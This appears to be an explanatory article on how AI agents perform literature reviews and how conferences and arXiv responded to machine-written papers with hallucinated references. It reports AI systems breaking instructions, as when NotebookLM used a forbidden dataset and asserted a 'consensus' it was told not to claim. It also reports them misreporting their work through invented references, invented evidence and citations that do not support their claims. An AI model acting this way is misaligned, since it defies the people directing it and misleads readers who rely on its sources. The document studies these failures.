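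Missing access is especially harmful when agents check whether a result is new. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that agents cannot compare a result with earlier work they cannot reach. The paper also reports that agents with access read more of the literature, across more fields, than its human authors could.

### What an exact phrase shows about keyword search

The plume test was well suited to keyword search, since every article on the list contains the words "Spanish plume" and the tools had the phrase from the start. Success depended mainly on whether the tools could search the articles' full text, because most articles mention the plume only in passing. A search of titles and abstracts, by keyword or by meaning, would miss many of them.

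With library access, the agents found about 80% of the articles by matching words. This method can therefore work well when the searcher knows the right term and can search full texts. The early research agents lacked at least one of these advantages. The first version of The AI Scientist worked from ten abstracts at a time and had to guess what other researchers might have called its idea. The plume test provides evidence about the effect of lacking full texts but not about the effect of having to guess terms, because no tool in the test had to find an idea under an unfamiliar name.

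*MetaSyn* (2026) gives a better comparison of search methods. It starts from research questions instead of a fixed phrase, and every method searches the same collection of papers for the studies that published meta-analyses had used. The first 100 results from a standard keyword method included 64.6% of these studies, compared with 77.8% for semantic search and 84.2% for a search model trained for the task.

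Keyword search is worse here, by 13 to 20 percentage points, but it still finds nearly two-thirds of the studies if the agent looks at 100 results. Sahu and colleagues' much lower figure of 15% came from a harder task, in which keyword queries had to recover whole bibliographies, including background on many subjects. So the claim that keyword search is to blame for poor reviews is partly right. How much keyword search harms a review depends on the question, whether the index covers full texts and how many results the agent reads.

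An agent that reads more results also has to pick out the studies it needs from among more papers. In *MetaSyn*, a pool of 200 results contained an average of about 17 of the studies that the human reviewers had used.

### Two relevant lists with little in common

Experts and AI tools can also choose different papers without either being wrong. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared their choices for eight new research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher in the field listed up to 50 important papers. Three AI tools from mid-2025 did the same: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

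The tools' lists had very little in common with the experts' lists. ChatGPT Deep Research matched the experts on only 18 papers, or 5.4% of the combined total, and the other two tools did worse. These figures understate the overlap, because a paper counted as a match only if the tool and the expert also put it in the same category, such as "recent" or "highly cited".

The experts then judged the papers that only the AI had found. They considered 119 of ChatGPT Deep Research's 139 extra papers (86%) relevant, and half of Gemini's. No second expert searched for the same project, so we do not know how much two experts' lists would have overlapped.

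Judging by the titles, Hell and colleagues concluded that the AI tools were "more key-word driven", while the experts also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring research areas. They did not measure this impression, but one project illustrates it well. For a project on whether a certain kind of field could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe, the expert's 14 papers included basic theory about such fields, while ChatGPT-4o stayed close to cosmology.

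In July 2026, the researchers gave the same project to a newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5. All of its bibliographic details were correct, a clear improvement on ChatGPT-4o. But like the older model, it found four of the expert's 14 papers and stayed close to cosmology. These results come from one project, which is not enough to measure progress.

### Telling a discussion from a mention

In the reading task, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM the PDFs of all 102 plume articles, so the tools didn't have to search for them. NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers from documents the user uploads, ran on Gemini 3.5. Each tool had to fill in a table with one row per article, including how the article used the term and a supporting quotation.

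All three tools recognized the 18 substantial articles, but so would a tool that called every article substantial, and Codex and NotebookLM came close to doing that. Codex misjudged 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial (79%), NotebookLM 65 (77%) and Claude Code 34 (40%). Of the articles that Codex called substantial, only 21% actually were substantial.

The quotations were much better. Codex and Claude Code quoted the articles word for word every time, and NotebookLM did so in 94 of 101 cases. A tool can therefore quote an article accurately and still misjudge how extensively it covers the subject. A check that only compares quotations with their sources would find no errors in Codex's output.

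Someone writing a review who mistakes 66 passing remarks for discussions of the plume will greatly overestimate how much evidence there is about it.

### Two experts score the syntheses

The same three tools then each wrote a synthesis of the articles, covering ten themes such as how the concept had developed, where the air comes from and where the articles disagree. Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who had not worked on the 2025 review, scored the texts from 1 to 5 on each criterion without knowing which tool had written them. The table shows the average scores for accuracy and insight.

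| Tool | Accuracy, Schultz | Insight, Schultz | Accuracy, Anderson-Frey | Insight, Anderson-Frey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues describe the results as largely accurate but with little insight. Anderson-Frey's scores fit that description, and she called one text "just a summary without any insights". Schultz's scores fit it less well, because he rated all three tools above the middle of the scale for insight and rated Claude Code almost as highly for insight as for accuracy. He was harsher in his written comments, where he compared the tools to undergraduates who write something that does not answer the question.

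The two experts gave the same score only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently. They also didn't score a human-written synthesis by the same method, so the scores don't measure how far the tools fell short of a person.

On the theme of where the literature agrees, all three tools sounded more certain than the articles justified. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", even though the prompt included an instruction not to call anything a consensus unless the articles showed it.

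Another text described the plume as a warm, moist layer, which contradicts the original definition of the plume as dry air. Several of the articles contain the same mistake, so a citation check could easily find a source that supports it. A reviewer needed to compare the articles, see that they conflict and explain where the confusion came from, but the tool repeated the mistake. None of the three texts mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air coming from Africa, although that is central to the debate about where the plume's air originates.

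Both direct quotations in NotebookLM's synthesis had errors. It attributed one to a 2024 article that does not contain it. The words come from a referee's comment on the manuscript, although the prompt had told the tool to use only the supplied articles. The other had the wrong page number.

### More citations, and a prompt that discouraged insight

The tools also differed in how many articles they cited. Treating the 18 substantial articles as the standard list gives these scores:

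| Tool | Articles cited | Substantial articles cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 27 | 13 | 48% | 72% | 58% |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 16 | 39% | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 79 | 18 | 23% | 100% | 37% |

Schultz ranked Claude Code first overall and Codex last, the exact reverse of the ranking by F1. Anderson-Frey put Codex first, but her averages for the three tools were almost equal. A good F1 score for references evidently did not guarantee a text that an expert would prefer. Claude Code achieved full recall by citing more than three-quarters of the collection, so its list does not show that it could pick out the important articles.

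The prompt may have contributed to the lack of insight. It required a source and page for every claim and forbade outside knowledge, but did not reward good interpretation. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged cautious answers. Scoring a review by citation recall can also encourage caution. A prompt that asked the tools to explain why articles disagree might have produced more interesting text, perhaps with more errors.

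The tools did better at suggesting future research. NotebookLM only listed gaps that authors had already named. Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the articles lacked, such as a clear definition of the plume and a study across many events of where its air comes from. The 2025 review makes similar recommendations, but it may have been in the models' training data, because it appeared more than a year before the test.

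### Finding a research gap when the papers are supplied

A new project also starts with identifying what is missing from a literature. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), Si, Chu and colleagues tested this with AutoHRS, which uses 152 papers that the ICLR 2026 conference had selected for oral presentation. For each paper, they gave an agent a set of earlier papers and a broad topic such as "Agent Safety", and asked it for research ideas.

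The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an old model by November 2026, when the study appeared. The researchers chose it because its training ended before the ICLR papers came out, so it could not recall them.

A language model turned each human idea into a checklist, which people then corrected. Groups of items covered the problem, the gap in earlier work, the reason for the approach and the method. A model then judged whether each generated idea contained each item.

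| Share of checklist items fully matched | Best idea for each paper | All ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 42% | 24% |
| Gap in earlier work | 16% | 5% |
| Reason for the approach | 12% | 5% |
| Method | 12% | 5% |

The agent often recognized the general problem but rarely identified the same gap as the human authors. Search cannot explain this, because the agent was given the relevant papers. According to GPT-6 Astra, in 78.4% of cases the agent built its idea by combining parts of those papers. The researchers checked 20 cases by hand and found this pattern in 17 of the agent's ideas and none of the corresponding human ones.

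An idea with a low match can still be good, because the same papers can suggest many worthwhile projects and the human authors pursued only one of them. Si, Chu and colleagues did not give the papers to a second group of human researchers, who might also have missed most of the checklist. The scores rose when the agent received a narrower topic, which suggests part of the mismatch came from having too many possible directions. Combining existing methods can also produce good research.

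The finding about combinations is therefore more useful than the 16%. An agent that mostly joins parts of the papers it has read may overlook a problem that none of them mentions. It may also propose a combination that someone has already tried in a paper outside the supplied set, so its proposals still need a good novelty check.

### Finding a source and not using it

An agent may also find the right source and then ignore it. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for such failures in 800 complete research runs. Eight agents each attempted the 100 tasks in their test, AutoResearchEval, which are based on published studies in seven fields. Another AI agent read the logs, code and reports to identify what went wrong. On 50 runs, it agreed fairly well with human experts.

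It found shallow searches in 54.9% of runs. In 33.9%, the agent found relevant knowledge but did not apply it to its experiment. In 19.0%, it cited sources that did not support its claims. The table shows the number of runs with each failure for five of the eight models. Each model did 100 runs, so the counts are also percentages.

| Model | Shallow search | Retrieved knowledge not used | Citation does not support claim |
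|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58 | 37 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 | 42 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 39 | 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49 | 25 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71 | 12 | 7 |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found the paper its task was based on. It noted that the paper's method was well defined and repeatable, then used a different measure of its own. The run received full marks because its conclusion happened to point in the same direction as the paper's. A score based on the conclusion alone would not reveal that the agent had ignored its most important source.

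In another run, the same model cited a real paper about how seismic waves weaken deep inside the Earth. The paper attributes the weakening to temperature, but the model used it to support a claim that the composition of the rock was responsible.

The rates should be read with care because the researchers switched off web access in 30 of the 100 tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash has 71 shallow searches but could search the web in only 70 tasks, so the judge must have marked it down at least once for not searching when it could not. The low figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the last two columns do not necessarily indicate better performance, because an agent that retrieves little has less knowledge to ignore. GPT-5 mini also had the most runs with invented or untraceable evidence.

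The runs also had a four-hour time limit, and Fei and colleagues could not rule out that some searches were shallow because the agent was short of time. More time would not obviously help in the runs where the agent had found the source and set it aside.

### Turning criticism into support

Reviews should also show readers where researchers disagree. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested whether language models do this when writing citations. They took 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2025 and removed one citing sentence at a time. A model was given the surrounding sentences and details such as the paper's title and the section heading, and had to write a replacement and choose the papers to cite.

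A second model then labeled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. In the human sentences, 19% of citations were contrasting. For the six tested models, the share ranged from 10.7% to 17.2%. It was about 11% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick, 13% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 14% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen2.5-72B, and 17% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

In one example, the human authors wrote that language models fail to use "theory of mind", an understanding of what others think, in practice. GPT-5.1 filled the same gap with a sentence saying that language models can show such abilities, and cited a different paper. Across the test, the models turned a contrasting sentence into a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases and did the reverse in only 3.6% to 7.6%.

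Three people who labeled a small sample of sentences also found fewer contrasting citations in GPT-5.1's versions, so bias in the judge does not seem to explain the result.

The task may explain some of this tendency. The human authors knew what their paper was arguing and which results they disputed, while the model saw only two neighbouring sentences. A model writing a whole paper would have more context. The lack of a search tool was not the main cause, since giving GPT-5.1 live web search left the tendency essentially unchanged.

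The models also tended to cite papers that were more famous than those people cited, especially in support of a claim. When the models did write a contrasting citation, the cited work was 1.6 to 3.3 years older than in human contrasting citations. This is a particular problem in related-work sections, where contrasting citations often introduce the rival methods that a new method has to beat. The models' training had ended before the conference papers appeared, but the age gap remained when Liu, Chen and colleagues looked only at cited works that could have been in the training data.

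People cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with at most 1.6% for the models. A model could therefore introduce researchers to work from outside their own circle of collaborators, even if it describes that work too favorably.

### What is known about newer models

The newest models that did the reviewing in these studies were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in the plume test. The AutoHRS study used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 only to prepare or judge the material, so it did not test how well they search and synthesize a literature.

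Progress looks uneven, as in the physics comparison. In AutoResearchEval, Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures overall, but it searched shallowly more often than GLM-5.2 did.

Al Kalbani and colleagues have published their prompts and results so that others can repeat the plume test on newer models. A repeat would have to guard against models that already have the answer. The researchers also tested NotebookLM on the original search task, but excluded its results because it used the 2025 review's public dataset despite instructions not to.

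## 2025 to 2026: how publishers and conferences responded to machine-written scholarship

The plume test relied on a list of articles that specialists had already compiled, but conference organizers have no such list for the thousands of papers they receive. Most of their new rules therefore target faults that a checker can find without knowing the field, especially hallucinated references.

### arXiv: peer review first, then a one-year ban

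In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) unless they had already passed peer review at a journal or conference. The stated reason, quoted by 404 Media, was a flood of papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues".

That complaint is about weak synthesis, which citation checks cannot detect. arXiv leaves peer reviewers to judge synthesis, and good surveys by specialists must now wait for peer review too. The rule doesn't cover the related-work sections of ordinary research papers, where autonomous agents do most of their reviewing.

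In May 2026, arXiv added a penalty for authors who do not check what a language model writes for them. They lose access for a year, and after that arXiv accepts their papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty in a post reproduced by FlowingData (2026), arguing that such carelessness means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

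The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a hallucinated reference or a leftover note from the model asking the author to fill in the real numbers. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the same threshold to CERN Courier (2026). This threshold protects authors from mistaken accusations, but a bibliography of only five real papers would never meet it. Citing a real source for a claim it doesn't make probably wouldn't either, since people make that mistake too.

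Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) supported arXiv's ban but doubted that it could be enforced at scale. Five months later, in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (2026), the computer scientist Nihar Shah listed ten arXiv papers and 20 submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference that still contained placeholders or instructions to replace the results. One described all its values as simulated. The list shows that even the most obvious warning signs get through, though Shah cautions that these statements don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

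### A hundred invented references at NeurIPS

In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported hallucinated references in papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with a program that searches for each reference online, and a person then checked the references the program could not find. GPTZero published 100 confirmed cases from 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. The company sells the program, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but it listed every case and anyone can check them.

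A single paper contains 13 of the 100 cases. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and 27 as references with only some details wrong. One of the milder entries cites a real paper, MuSR, but leaves out two authors, adds another and gives the wrong conference, though a reader could still find the paper in seconds.

The NeurIPS board replied that the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated". It suggested that authors may have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. Goldman (2026) printed the board's full statement in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*.

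One case supports this explanation. GPTZero found no match for the title or authors listed in a reference to "Mineclip" in a paper called AutoSciDACT. The paper's authors replied that the entry was a mistake and supplied the reference they had meant, a real paper titled "Mine your own view". An entry that matches nothing can therefore still be a mistaken reference to a work the authors knew. Nobody has established how many of the other 99 have a similar explanation.

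*Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, criticizes the board's response. It proposes calling a reference hallucinated if an average reader can't work out in a reasonable time which paper it refers to. By this test, "Mineclip" would count as hallucinated and the MuSR entry would not. That seems right, because a reader trying to trace a claim can't use what only the authors know.

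At least three reviewers read each of these papers and missed the hallucinated references, although NeurIPS had told them to flag hallucinations. Checking references takes no expertise, but looking up dozens of them takes time.

### What the machine-learning conferences now reject

Before deciding which papers to accept for 2026, ICLR used a program to search for invented references by comparing those in each submission with bibliographic databases and a web search. According to ICLR, the program wrongly flagged many references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore looked at every paper with flagged references, and authors could appeal. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) announced that it would also reject papers that made extensive use of language models without disclosing it.

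Checking citations at a large conference is a lot of work because even an accurate checker raises many false alarms. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions. If they cited about 59 works each, as the human-written ICLR papers in the PaperOrchestra study did, they contained about 1.15 million references. A checker that wrongly flagged just 1% of them would raise about 11,500 false alarms. The Decoder reports that general-purpose commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flag nearly half of all genuine citations as invented.

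ICLR rejected 779 submissions without a full decision, but that total covers every kind of violation, so the number with invented references is unclear. During final checks for its 2026 meeting, ACL, the language-technology conference, found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent work. It withdrew their acceptance after experts confirmed each case. ACL requires authors to confirm "the existence and relevance of every cited source", but its final checks covered only existence.

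The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook makes authors responsible for every reference and treats hallucinated citations as a violation of the conference's code of conduct. Authors must also cite any paper that influenced their work, and NeurIPS expects them to discuss even very recent work on the same problem. This rule is the most relevant to the faults of the early research agents, but a program cannot enforce it by looking up the papers in the bibliography, because a reviewer has to know of the missing paper. NeurIPS asks reviewers who dispute a paper's novelty to supply references.

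Other rules concern who wrote the text. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. To enforce this, the track used the AI detector Pangram, rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and requested evidence, such as earlier drafts, for another 123 (NeurIPS, 2026). When the chairs tested the detector on ten papers written by ChatGPT, it caught seven at the strictest threshold. Such a detector can identify machine-written prose, but it doesn't measure how well a paper covers the literature, so a shallow review written by a person would pass.

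FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned machine-written text for 2026 but will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). The computer-vision conference CVPR will require a statement about AI use with every 2027 submission, even if the authors used none, and will reject papers with fabricated content. A disclosure may lead a reviewer to look more closely, but it does not by itself reveal faults in the paper's literature review.

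### Who should do the checking?

All these conferences hold human authors responsible for the whole paper. ACL's chairs argue that a citation is a formal claim about how two works are related, so inventing one is a serious breach whether a person or a program does it. Another argument is that authors can check references more easily than conferences can, because each author has only about 59 to check and knows what each one is for, while a conference has a million and doesn't know what anyone meant by them.

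The penalties can seem harsh, but authors would have little reason to check their references before submitting if the only consequence were a correction. ACL withdrew acceptance from papers that reviewers had judged worth publishing, and some authors may already have booked travel. The conference later decided that they would have to resubmit through the normal process. For a paper with one garbled background reference, a correction would have repaired the record with much less harm to the authors.

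The chairs of the NeurIPS position-paper track argue that submitting machine-written text "externalises the cost of verifying that work", because authors save time on writing while reviewers must work out whether anyone has checked the ideas. Reviewers were already overloaded, as submissions to the NeurIPS main track had risen from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025.

Some reviewers now use language models for part of their work. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, assigned each reviewer to a policy that either banned these models or allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the respondents under the ban admitted in a later survey that they had used one anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, so the true rate is uncertain. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues,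 2026) reports that ICML also rejected 497 papers because their authors had broken its AI rules while reviewing for the conference.

Both arguments imply that authors should remove invented references before anyone else sees the paper, but they don't settle who should find missing references. An author who relied on an agent because the field was unfamiliar cannot see what the agent overlooked, even if the rules hold that author responsible, and a reviewer who could see it may not have time to look.

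### A conference with AI as author and reviewer

Agents4Science, a virtual conference held on October 22, 2025, reversed the usual rules by requiring an AI system to be the main author. According to its *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), bans on AI authorship encourage researchers to hide how much AI contributed. Authors therefore filled in a checklist of how much AI had done at each stage of the research.

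The organizers also ran agents that counted how many of each submission's references they could verify. Like the checks at ICLR and ACL, this count can reveal invented references but not relevant papers that a submission failed to cite.

AI systems also reviewed the papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) says that these systems ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and that the organizers gave them sample reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 as a guide. Sample reviews can show a model how strict to be and what a review should look like, but they contain little of the literature on a new paper's subject, so they are unlikely to help a model notice that the paper omits competing work.

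### STOC asks authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each submission to its 2027 meeting. At least one author must appear in the video and explain the problem, the main ideas and what is new compared with earlier work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The deadline was November 16, 2026, and STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

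In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC committee says AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or the field. The committee expects more submissions, including more mediocre ones, and speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own results. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* reported in September 2026 that authors at the machine-learning journal TMLR had already failed to answer an editor's basic questions about their papers.

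A video can expose an author who doesn't understand the result or can't say how it differs from earlier work. It is a weaker test than an editor's questions, because the author can rehearse a script and nobody can interrupt. It is also a poor test for missing references. The two computer scientists who thought GPT-5's proof was a new result could have explained it very well without knowing of Noga Alon's paper.

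STOC's practice of posting all submissions publicly with the authors' names may do more to catch such cases, because an earlier author can recognize a result and speak up. The conference posts them partly to discourage unfinished drafts and partly so that reviewers can use language models without breaching confidentiality.

STOC reviewers don't have to watch authors' videos. The committee says it mainly evaluates the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This would save reviewers time but could lead them to reject good work by poor speakers.

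STOC also limits each author to five papers. After about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, it had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its public list has 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members. The committee calls its rules experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

### Faster reviews under human oversight

AI may also give specialists more time for checking by speeding up their own literature reviews. On December 3, 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* covered a paper by researchers at the University of Oxford and Imperial College London. They found that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, but people would still have to oversee the work to ensure accuracy.

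How much time this saves depends on how long the oversight takes. If AI cuts a specialist's 120-hour review to six hours, but the specialist then needs 30 hours to look for missing papers and check the claims against their sources, the whole job takes 36 hours. That is about three times as fast, instead of 20 times. Skipping the search for missing papers would save more time, but the specialist could not tell what the AI had left out.
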